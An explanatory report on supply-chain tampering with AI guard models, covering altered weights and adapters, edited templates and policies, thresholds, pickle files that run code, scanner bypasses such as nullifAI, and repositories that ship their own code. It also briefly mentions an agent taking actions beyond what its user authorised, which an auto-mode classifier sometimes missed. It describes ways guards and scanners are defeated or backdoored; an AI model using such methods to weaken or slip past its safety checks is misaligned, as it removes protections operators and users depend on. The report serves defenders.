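# Supply-chain tampering with AI guard models: weights, data and software dependencies

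## What a guard model is and what it is built from

A guard model is an AI model that classifies the inputs or outputs of another AI system, so that the system's operator can block, redact or review some of them. Most guard models are language models fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of safe and unsafe text. Operators use them because the system's main model sometimes complies with harmful requests despite its training to refuse them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper that introduces one such guard, describes guard models as a common safety layer for language models.

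A guard is also software that somebody downloads, configures and updates. Supply-chain tampering means deliberately altering the guard's files, the data behind it, or the software packages it depends on. A successful attacker may change what the guard lets through, or take control of the machine that runs it. The possible damage depends on which part the attacker reaches. A running guard has about ten parts, usually from several publishers.

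### One request through the pipeline

When a customer types a question into a retailer's support chatbot that uses a guard model, the retailer's application sends the message to the guard before the main model receives it. Software around the guard wraps the message in fixed instructions, often with a list of forbidden categories, and the guard returns a verdict. For example, according to Meta's documentation page *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Llama Guard 4 generates "safe" or "unsafe" and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The 14 possible categories include violent crimes, privacy and election misinformation.

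The verdict has no effect until application code acts on it. The application may block the message, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it to a person. If the message passes, the main model writes a reply, which the application can send through a second check before the customer sees it. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a software library for running many guards, says on its *Llama Guard* page that this second check covers the customer's message and the reply together, so the guard judges the reply in context.

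An operator can use either check alone. An input check catches unsafe content before the main model processes it. An output check lets the main model respond to an unsafe prompt and blocks the response only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

Real deployments are often more complex than two checks in a row. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes running small, fast classifiers first to find content in a sensitive domain such as biology, then passing only that content to a slower reasoning model. The slower model sometimes runs asynchronously, so a user may see a reply before the check finishes, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if the check finds a problem. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak,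 Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents such cascades as a standard choice for safety teams. Each guard in a cascade has its own files, which an attacker could tamper with separately.

### Guard models in use

Meta describes Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, as its latest safeguard model. To download it from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models (a "model hub"), users must log in, give their legal name and date of birth, and accept a licence. Hugging Face counted 76,428 downloads in one month. NVIDIA also offers the model as a hosted service (*meta / llama-guard-4-12b*), with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

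OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard through Hugging Face in October 2025, in sizes of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It released a second guard, Privacy Filter, on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Privacy Filter marks names, account numbers, passwords and other personal data so that software can mask them. OpenAI distributes it through Hugging Face and GitHub.

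Alibaba's Qwen team develops Qwen3Guard and publishes it on two hubs, Hugging Face and ModelScope. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three sizes and two variants, Gen and Stream. Gen judges a complete text, while Stream gives a verdict at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the main model writes. IBM's current guard, Granite Guardian 4.1, is a direct replacement for version 3.3 and is available on Hugging Face and IBM's own watsonx platform.

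New guards released in 2026 include Mistral AI's Shieldstral, in August, and CoPE-B-S1, which the safety company Zentropi launched in October. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) lists three launch forms, which are weights on Hugging Face, a container on Docker Hub (a ready-made package of the serving software) and a hosted service. An operator who downloads the weights can inspect the files and keep copies of them, but a hosted service only receives text and returns a verdict, so its users have no files to inspect.

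### What a running guard loads

The table lists the parts of a guard that an operator runs on their own machines. Some guards have no adapter, and some have a fixed policy.

| Part | Who usually publishes it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The guard's publisher, starting from a base model that is often another company's | The judgement itself: the learned numbers that turn text into a verdict |
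| Configuration | The guard's publisher | The model's dimensions and default settings |
| Tokenizer | The base model's publisher; the guard's publisher ships a copy | How text becomes the numbered tokens that the model processes |
| Chat template | The guard's publisher | The exact text placed around the item under review |
| Policy text | The operator, or the guard's publisher | What counts as a violation |
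| Adapter | The guard's publisher or a third party | Adjustments on top of a base model's weights |
| The adapter's base model | Often a different publisher | Everything the adapter leaves alone |
| Threshold | The operator, sometimes from a published default | How high a score must be to count as unsafe |
| Inference library | An open-source project or company | Loading the files and running the calculation |
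| Surrounding framework | The operator or a third party | What reaches the guard, and what happens after the verdict |

The weights are by far the largest part of a guard model, and few publishers train them from scratch. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests 18 guard models, reports that NVIDIA built NemotronGuard on Meta's Llama 3.1 and that the research institute Ai2 built WildGuard on a model from Mistral. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting its own Llama 4 Scout down to a smaller network and training that network on safety data. Llama Guard 4 still uses Llama 4's tokenizer. Weights stored in pickle, an older file format, can run code when a program loads them, unlike weights stored in the newer safetensors format.

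Adapters can add another link to a guard model's supply chain. An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that modifies a much larger model without replacing it, and the most common technique for making one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes how Meta fine-tuned Llama-2-7B into the first Llama Guard, and how other researchers then used LoRA to make two versions of that guard, Aegis-Guard Defensive and Aegis-Guard Permissive. IBM also publishes LoRA adapters for Granite Guardian that handle narrower tasks.

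A small addition can change many of a guard model's verdicts. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted adapters into Llama Guard 3 to help it recognise harmful text that an attacker had disguised. The adapters added less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. On one benchmark, they raised accuracy on disguised text from between 0% and 18%, depending on the disguise, to between 86% and 100%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell from 100% to 92%. Lv and colleagues were trying to strengthen the guard, but nothing in the mechanism prevents an adapter from weakening it.

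The chat template and the policy text are easier to overlook because they are short and readable. In Granite Guardian, the operator passes the template a setting that selects which risk the model judges, such as attempts to break the main model's safety training or errors in the use of software tools. IBM warns that using the model outside its specified template may lead to unexpected or harmful outputs. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the whole policy, and the model applies it afresh to each item. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* presents this as the model's main advantage, since the operator can change the rules without retraining, but anyone else who can edit the policy file can change them too.

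The inference library is the general-purpose software that loads a model and runs it. Examples include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's transformers. Some guards need specific versions of the library. The instructions for Llama Guard 4 include installing a preview version of transformers directly from GitHub. Part of Qwen3Guard-Stream comes as program code, and the operator has to turn on an option that allows this code to run. According to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard Stream* page, the code works with transformers from version 4.51 up to, but not including, version 5, so an operator using this guard cannot simply move to the newest release.

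Frameworks are the outermost layer. Some coordinate several guards, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, which SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* covered at its launch. Others translate between a guard and an application, and that translation determines how the guard's answer is interpreted. Granite Guardian answers "yes" if a text meets a criterion and "no" if it does not. Mozilla.ai's library treats "yes" as a violation and "no" as a pass, according to its *GraniteGuardian* page. An operator who writes a criterion describing acceptable text, such as "the text is polite", will therefore block polite messages and pass rude ones, even if no model file has been altered.

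### Error rates and thresholds

Guards make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful item that the guard passes as safe, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items it passes. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags as unsafe, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of harmful English replies and flags 11% of harmless ones. Suppose the retailer's chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. At those rates, the guard catches 69 of the harmful replies and misses 31, a false negative rate of 31%. It also flags 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless replies. Of the 1,158 flagged replies, about one in 17 is harmful.

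Meta measured these rates on its own test set and weighted each hazard category equally, so rates in real use would differ. Across seven other languages, the guard caught only 43% of harmful items and wrongly flagged just 3% of harmless ones, so it misses many harmful items even when nobody has tampered with it.

Many guards produce a score instead of a word, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. With Shieldstral, the operator asks a yes-or-no question about the content, and the model returns the probability of "yes". According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the operator can compare this probability with a threshold or use it to rank items. If a reply scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it pass. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Eisele's (2026) walkthrough for Java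 programmers, *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, has developers calibrate the thresholds with their own tests.

Qwen3Guard has a coarser version of the same control. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator chooses whether controversial items count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen team scored both modes by F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. On prompts from one public test set, ToxicChat, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Changing one setting can therefore shift a guard's F1 score by 14 or 15 points without any change to the weights, and the operator may keep that setting in a file that may not be treated as part of the model.

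### Hubs, repositories, revisions and hashes

On a model hub, each publisher has an account, and each model has a repository, which is a folder of files with a history of changes. A repository's address is the account name, a slash and the repository name, as in "openai/privacy-filter". The part before the slash is the main indication of who made the files. "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which The Hacker News (2026) reported as malicious, differed from the real address only in that part.

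The Hugging Face account project-free-llama hosts a copy of Llama Guard 4 along with Meta's documentation. Hosting a copy does not prove bad intent, because Meta's licence allows redistribution on certain conditions. But an operator who downloads this copy depends on whoever controls the account, and Meta's reputation is little evidence that they can be trusted.

Every time a publisher saves a change, the hub records a new revision of the whole repository. It labels each revision with a commit hash, a string of 40 letters and digits usually shortened to seven on the hub's pages. Software calculates a hash from the contents of a file or revision. Changing even one character produces a completely different hash, so anyone who has recorded the old hash can detect the change. The hash does not show who made the change or whether they had permission; publishers need signatures for that.

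In *granite-guardian-3.1-2b*, one of IBM's older guard models, the configuration file is 886 bytes at revision a66e3df. At revision 2512fde, which IBM's repository holds on a side branch for a proposed edit, the file has the same name but is 787 bytes. Nothing here looks wrong, and publishers often correct such files. But both revisions share one repository name, so an operator cannot tell from the name alone which configuration they have.

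Most sample code identifies a model by name alone. Meta's example for Llama Guard 4 loads "meta-llama/Llama-Guard-4-12B" without specifying a revision, so the library fetches whatever the repository's main branch contains that day.

### When the guard gives no verdict

A guard can fail to return a usable result, for example because the machine crashed, the request timed out, or the model produced text that the framework cannot interpret. A system that fails open then lets the traffic through, while one that fails closed blocks it. Mozilla.ai's library fails closed for Qwen3Guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard* page, if the library finds no severity label in the model's output, it marks the item as not valid and records a parsing failure.

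If the retailer's system fails open, an attacker can disable the guard by crashing it, and customers may not notice. If it fails closed, the same attack can take the whole chatbot offline, and so can an ordinary software bug. A company that loses money during downtime has an obvious reason to prefer failing open, while a service that handles dangerous material has a strong reason to fail closed and accept the outages.

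The fail-open or fail-closed setting applies only when the guard's verdict is missing or unreadable. A guard with altered weights or an edited policy can still return "safe" in the expected format for a harmful item, and the system will then pass that item under either setting.

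## What counts as tampering, and whether guard models are a special case

Supply-chain tampering with a guard model is an unauthorised or deceptive change to something the guard loads or something its makers used to build it. The change must happen before the altered guard judges any traffic. The definition includes changes to training and calibration data, which shape the guard even though the running software never loads them.

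Most of this follows official usage. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *tampering* in its glossary as an intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems has an entry called *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, which lists what an attacker can reach: hardware, data and its annotations, the software around the model, and the model itself.

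Defining tampering only as "unauthorised" change is too narrow, because publishers have the right to change their own repositories. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a publisher that offers a sound component, waits until people rely on it, and then releases a malicious update. Nobody has broken into the account, so only the deception makes this tampering. According to the entry, operators often examine a component most closely before they first adopt it, so a later malicious update is more likely to go unnoticed.

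### Evasion, error and honest updates

In evasion, an attacker leaves the guard intact and sends it an input crafted so that the guard misjudges it. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. The difference affects which defences can work. An evasive message often has something odd that a filter could find. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, points out that when someone has altered the weights, the input can be normal, so defences that examine inputs find nothing unusual. Controls outside the model can still help. For example, if an attacker alters a model so that it never finishes its answer, an external length limit still cuts it off.

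Some attacks have features of both. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, so it requires both an altered model and an input with that feature. It counts as tampering because the input would have no special effect on an intact guard. An attacker can also flip bits in a machine's memory while a guard is running. This falls outside the definition because it changes the weights after the guard has loaded them. It requires physical access to the hardware or a foothold on the same machine.

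Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a harder case, in which they assumed that an attacker could edit the prompt template that a user's client software adds to every message. With about 30 added characters, they made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. The guard ran on a server that the attacker could not touch, and none of its files changed. This is evasion, although the attacker delivers it by tampering with another program. Adding the same characters to the guard's own chat template would be tampering with the guard. A hash check of the guard's files would detect that change, but not the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested.

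Safeguards can fail through ordinary error, without an attacker. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports tests of five guards on items with and without retrieved documents. Adding a single harmless, irrelevant document flipped some verdicts. Faults in the surrounding software can also disable a safeguard. In January 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails with confidentiality labels because of a code error, although customers had set rules against this, according to Underhill (2026) in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*.

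A benign update can damage a guard as much as a malicious one. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for refusal words. Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 prompts to refusing none, and WildGuard went from seven to one. Llama Guard 3's internal representations changed less. None of the retrained Granite Guardian's replies was a refusal or a harmful answer, so the outcome in a real system would depend on whether it fails open or closed.

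A company updating a guard would normally train it on labelled safe and unsafe text instead of general questions and answers, so a typical update may do much less harm than this one. But the experiment shows that someone can ruin a guard without hostile intent or harmful training examples. The resulting weights do not record why anyone made the change, so establishing tampering requires evidence from outside the model, such as who changed the files, whether they had permission, and whether they described the change truthfully.

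### Host compromise and altered verdicts

Tampering can cause two separate harms. In a host compromise, the attacker gains control of the machine that loads or runs the guard. With altered verdicts, the guard runs normally but gives answers its operator would not want. MITRE groups both under one technique, *Manipulate AI Model*, which covers changes to a model's behaviour and malware that runs when a program loads the model. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* distinguishes attacks on how software loads a model file from attacks on the model's logic, which is more useful to a defender than a single category.

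Host compromise can happen without changing any verdicts. The fake Privacy Filter repository and a compromised release of guardrails-ai, a Python package for running guards, both threatened the computers of people who downloaded them. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* reports that these versions, available for just over five hours, contained malware that stole credentials. The attackers also released an infected version of Trivy, a security scanner. They could profit from the access these tools had without changing what the scanner reported.

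An attacker can also change a guard's verdicts without compromising the host. Suppose someone fine-tunes a guard to pass one category of harmful text and publishes it in safetensors format. The file is safe to load, and a malware scanner finds nothing. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that, for tampered models in general, safe formats and scanners deal with code that runs on loading and do not inspect how the model behaves afterwards.

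An attacker who controls the machine can usually change the guard's verdicts by replacing its files or overwriting its answers. But altered weights that only produce "safe" or "unsafe" do not give an attacker control of the machine.

A tampered guard can pass what the attacker wants it to pass, which in NIST's terms is an integrity violation, or shut out legitimate users, which is an availability breakdown. Zhang and colleagues also caused mass refusals by corrupting training data. After fine-tuning on ten examples of harmless requests paired with refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests, while GPT-4o refused only 2%. Both are chat models, so the result may not carry over to separate guards.

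Mass blocking is much easier to notice because customers complain. It can still lead to missed harm if an operator turns the guard off under pressure to restore service.

### The argument for extra protection

The argument for giving guards more protection than other models has four premises: guards receive sensitive traffic, a missed detection raises no alarm, operators relax other checks because they have a guard, and many deployments use the same few guards. If all four are true, tampering with a guard would do more damage than tampering with another model and would go unnoticed for longer.

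Access to sensitive traffic hardly distinguishes guards from other components. In the retailer's chatbot, the main model reads the same messages as the guard, and the application may store them in its logs. Some guards receive less than the main model does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews actions by Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions. If a guard returns only a label, altering its weights gives it no way to send the traffic to an outsider, so the main risk to confidentiality is a compromised host.

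The claim about missing alarms is stronger. In Claude Code's auto mode, three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in a person. But if the classifier wrongly allows an action, the action simply runs. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic could measure this only because employees had refused those actions or someone had flagged them later.

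Monitoring the number of blocked items may not reveal the problem either. In the retailer example, Llama Guard 4 flagged 1,158 replies and missed 31 harmful ones. If tampering doubled the misses to 62, the number of flagged replies would fall by less than 3%, to 1,127. The retailer could easily mistake this for normal variation in traffic.

Some misses are noticed. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* says customers reported the Copilot fault, and they had reason to because the emails were theirs. A user who gets dangerous instructions past a guard has no such reason to report it. Fraud detectors and spam filters have the same weakness, since the people who benefit from their misses keep quiet. This weakness therefore distinguishes guards from chatbots, whose users can often see a bad answer, but not from other security classifiers.

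Claude Code also provides evidence on whether operators relax other checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on several plans would use the classifier instead of asking the user to approve each action. Here a guard replaced a human check, but that check was weak. Users had been approving 97% of requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

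These figures show that an intact classifier can be a good replacement for tired reviewers, but they do not measure what happens if someone tampers with it. An altered classifier might catch nothing, and the people who would have caught one dangerous command in seven would no longer be checking. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The classifier does not always replace human review, though. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and for users who work that way the classifier adds a check.

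Many deployments share a few guards. Llama Guard 4 is downloaded tens of thousands of times a month, so a malicious update to a repository that popular could spread far. Guards from the same family can also share weaknesses. When Zhang and colleagues optimised text against Llama Guard 3 and tried it on other models, Llama Guard 2 blocked 65.8% of harmless requests, the original Llama Guard blocked 27.8% and GPT-4o blocked 0.7%. An operator who adds a second guard from the same family may therefore get less protection than expected. But this experiment used crafted text, whereas a tampered file affects only the systems that load it or something built from it.

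Sharing models is also common across AI. NIST notes that developers often build a wide range of applications on a small number of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt). Tampering with one of these could affect chatbots and guards at once, which is a good reason to protect popular models, whatever they are for.

### How much power a verdict has

The main objection to treating guards as special is that the damage from a compromised host depends on what the machine can reach, not on what the model does. If the retailer runs its chatbot, its guard and a product-recommendation model on identical servers with the same passwords, malware in any of the three model files would do the same damage. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* describes full system compromise through malicious models or data without regard to what the model does. A guard on an isolated server with no credentials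 may therefore need less protection than a recommendation model on a server that holds customer accounts.

The objection applies to altered verdicts too, because a guard that only returns a label has little power of its own. *Model-as-a-Trojan* studies attacks in which an AI agent with tampered weights misuses its tools, for example to send private data to an outsider. A tampered guard cannot do this, and its false "safe" causes harm only if someone submits a harmful request and the main model complies despite its own training to refuse.

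The objection is correct about host compromise. A guard model's files and packages need the same protection as any other software downloaded to a machine with the same access.

Whether altered verdicts make guard models a special case depends on what the application does with the label. If the retailer's guard wrongly passes a rude reply, the result is some embarrassment. In auto mode, the classifier is what Anthropic calls "a substitute for a human approver", so a wrong verdict can let an agent delete data or publish private code. Anthropic runs that classifier itself, but an operator could give a downloaded guard the same authority. Extra protection makes sense where a verdict alone can permit a serious action and a miss would leave no trace. A fraud detector that releases payments would also warrant that protection, but many chatbot guards would not.

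The extra protection also has to test the guard's verdicts, which a malware scan does not do. After every change to the guard, an operator can rerun it on a fixed set of labelled harmful and harmless items. People can also review a sample of the traffic it passes. These checks could catch a broad loss of accuracy, whether from an attack or a careless update. They would probably miss a backdoor, because the test items and sampled traffic are unlikely to contain its trigger.

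## Model files that run code when loaded

Loading a guard model sometimes runs code supplied by its publisher. An attacker can use that code to run any program and take control of the host before the guard judges any messages. The main risks are Python files that publishers ship with the weights and weights saved in pickle format.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and a small interpreter inside Python follows them when a program loads the file. Most instructions do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the danger to instructions that import a Python function by name and instructions that call it with arguments taken from the file.

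Legitimate pickle files also need instructions that call functions, such as the one that reassembles a block of weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models. A malicious file names a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and Python calls it with all the permissions of the program loading the file. The attacker does not need a software bug, because pickle normally works by calling functions. After the malicious call, the remaining instructions can rebuild the genuine weights, so the guard then gives normal verdicts. Security researchers have publicly warned about the dangers of pickle since 2011.

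Attackers have put such files on public hubs. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran remote-access malware when a program loaded them. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. A more careful attacker would hide the same instructions in a file of the expected size.

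### What safetensors prevents and what it leaves open

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, stored as numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loading program only reads the header and copies numbers into memory. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted version of the format, describes safetensors as pure data and says the main libraries for running language models support it directly.

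The format protects the host only from the weights file. An attacker can still change the weights so that the guard passes harmful text. The repository can also contain Python code, a configuration file that points the loader to that code, and a chat template, which is a small program.

A folder with a safetensors file may also contain a pickle. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old file for users with older software. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle containing the training settings, although the original developers had released those models as safetensors. Since most guards are fine-tuned language models, their repositories could easily contain such a pickle too.

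Some other formats store data instead of instructions, but loading them can still run an attacker's code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined loading tools that advertise security features and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library whose files describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format that cannot run code. The loader has to turn that description into working objects, and an attacker can exploit mistakes in that step. Safetensors avoids the problem by storing only weights, so the model's structure has to come from software the operator has already installed or from code in the repository.

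### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered models only in pickle format received more than 400 million downloads a month.

In a newer survey, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier survey included popular repositories of any age, so the two figures suggest that recent publishers use pickle less, but they do not show that overall use fell from 45% to 9%. The rate among older guards is probably closer to 45%.

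Both surveys cover all kinds of models, from speech recognition to image generation, and neither gives a separate rate for guard models. Qin and colleagues name OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM among the publishers of popular pickle files. All three also publish guard models, but the survey lists only their accounts, not the specific models, so the files may be unrelated to moderation.

The file list in a guard model's repository gives a first indication of whether its weights are stored as pickle. Weight files with names ending in .bin, .pt or .pth usually are, but not always. Of 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of needing pickle because of their names, 580 did not.

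### How scanners judge a pickle

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them and checks the names of the functions the file would import against a list. Hugging Face runs one such scanner, PickleScan, on uploaded models and shows the result beside each file. PickleScan relies heavily on a denylist of functions known to be dangerous.

A denylist misses any dangerous function that nobody has added to it. Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions, many of which can start a program, open a file or fetch something from the internet. In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face and no scanner there detected it. The file used an import that could replace the intended model with one the attacker controlled. An attacker who replaced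 a guard this way could change its verdicts as well as run unwanted code.

Even with a complete list of dangerous functions, a scanner can miss malicious code if it doesn't read the file exactly as Python and PyTorch will. In January 2025, ReversingLabs, a software security company, found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the hub had not flagged, and named the technique nullifAI. In both files, the malicious instructions came first and the rest of the instruction list was broken. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so when ReversingLabs gave it a broken test file, it reported an error and no threat. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the file is valid, so the malicious code had already run by the time Python reached the broken part.

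The two models probably posed little danger themselves. Their creator had compressed them in an unusual format that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. The compression is probably also why PickleScan missed them. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files.

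Mismatches of this kind kept turning up. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three further flaws in PickleScan, all of which the security company rated critical:

- PickleScan chose how to read a file from the ending of its name, while PyTorch looked at the contents. A misnamed file could make the scan fail and still load normally.
- PickleScan gave up on archives with incorrect checksums (numbers used to detect damaged data), but PyTorch loaded them anyway.
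- PickleScan recognised some dangerous libraries only by their exact names, so it labelled a component of one of them "suspicious" when it should have said "dangerous".

JFrog reported the flaws on June 29, 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on September 2.

In nullifAI and the first two of JFrog's cases, the scanner returned an error instead of a clean result. JFrog recommends rejecting every file that fails to scan, which would have protected an operator in all of these cases. But this policy can also reject harmless files, and how many depends on the scanner. When Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on 715 files, nearly all of them harmless, PickleScan completed 97.5% of its scans and ModelScan only 69.8%. An operator who followed the policy with ModelScan would have rejected about 30% of the files.

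False alarms are the other weakness, and people who see many of them may well start ignoring correct warnings. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it could scan, about one in four. A third scanner, Fickling, which by default allows only a short list of approved functions, flagged 99.6%. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the survey "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found that all 21 were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function for a legitimate reason.

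Newer scanners try to judge what a file does with a function instead of checking only the function's name. Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, traces how the file would use each risky function and passes the relevant steps to a language model for a decision. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. *SafePickle* (2026) trains an ordinary classifier on features of the instruction list. On the paper's own set of 727 files, the classifier had an F1 score of 90 out of 100, while existing scanners scored between 7 and 63.

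These are large improvements, but each team assembled its own test set, and DITTO's includes the files that had exposed gaps in the older scanners. DITTO also passes text from a file to a language model. An attacker who wrote the file could try to mislead that model with crafted text, just as people try to evade guard models.

### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch can block dangerous instructions as it loads a file, so there is no need to predict what the file will do. Its "weights only" option replaces Python's normal pickle interpreter with one that can call only a short list of approved functions and stops with an error if the file tries to call anything else. PyTorch 1.13 introduced the option, and version 2.6 made it the default.

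Kellas and colleagues compared this option with two scanners and their own restricted loader, PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. PickleBall works out a separate list of approved functions for each software library.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file and applies a denylist | 9 | 16 |
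| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for listed actions | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch, weights only | Allows a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 0 | 51 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every attack but rejected many more harmless models than the scanners did. JFrog, which sells scanning products, argues that a well-maintained denylist is the better compromise, because strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, did switch off PyTorch's restriction so that their own models would load. In a wider sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% had at least one file that the restricted mode would refuse.

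The restricted mode would probably cause guard operators much less trouble than the 95 rejections suggest. All 95 came from four of the 16 libraries in the test: flair, one for audio and two for image recognition. The restricted mode loaded every harmless model from the other 12, including all 76 from a popular library for comparing sentences. An ordinary text classifier should behave more like those models, although the test included no guards. An operator also runs only a few guards and can check in minutes whether each one loads.

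In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a serious flaw in the restricted mode, CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code even with the "weights only" option on. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 fixed it. The flaw still matters where an old guard depends on an old PyTorch release, because the operator may have avoided upgrading to keep the guard working.

### Repositories that ship their own code

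Scanning and restricted loading do not cover Python files that a publisher deliberately includes with a model. A model with an unusual design may need its own code because the weights do not specify how to use them. In Hugging Face's transformers library, a user allows this code to run by setting `trust_remote_code`. The library then downloads the Python files and runs them with the user's full permissions.

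Qwen3Guard-Stream is among the small minority of models that need this option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. On ModelScope, the other hub that carries Qwen3Guard, the share was 4.65%. Publishers on Hugging Face created a few dozen such repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released major models. Nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for text generation, the kind of model from which most guards are derived.

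Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways hostile code could reach a user. An attacker can copy a good model and add code to the copy, take over a trusted publisher's account, or alter the files on their way to the user. The third way includes altering files in the cache, the folder where the library keeps downloads. Code altered there runs at the next load even if the publisher's repository is clean.

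The usual model scanners are little help with custom code that runs when a model is loaded, because they mainly inspect saved model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other tools on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in that code. General code analysers did report problems. Semgrep, for example, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, mostly for unsafe use of pickle. These findings point to careless programming, but they do not show whether a publisher is hostile.

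In 2026, leaving `trust_remote_code` off failed to keep such code from running in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Zaban and Shani (2026) reported in *FaceHugger* that a malicious repository could run code on any machine that loaded it, without the user's permission. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package*, this could happen even when the user had explicitly set the option to false.

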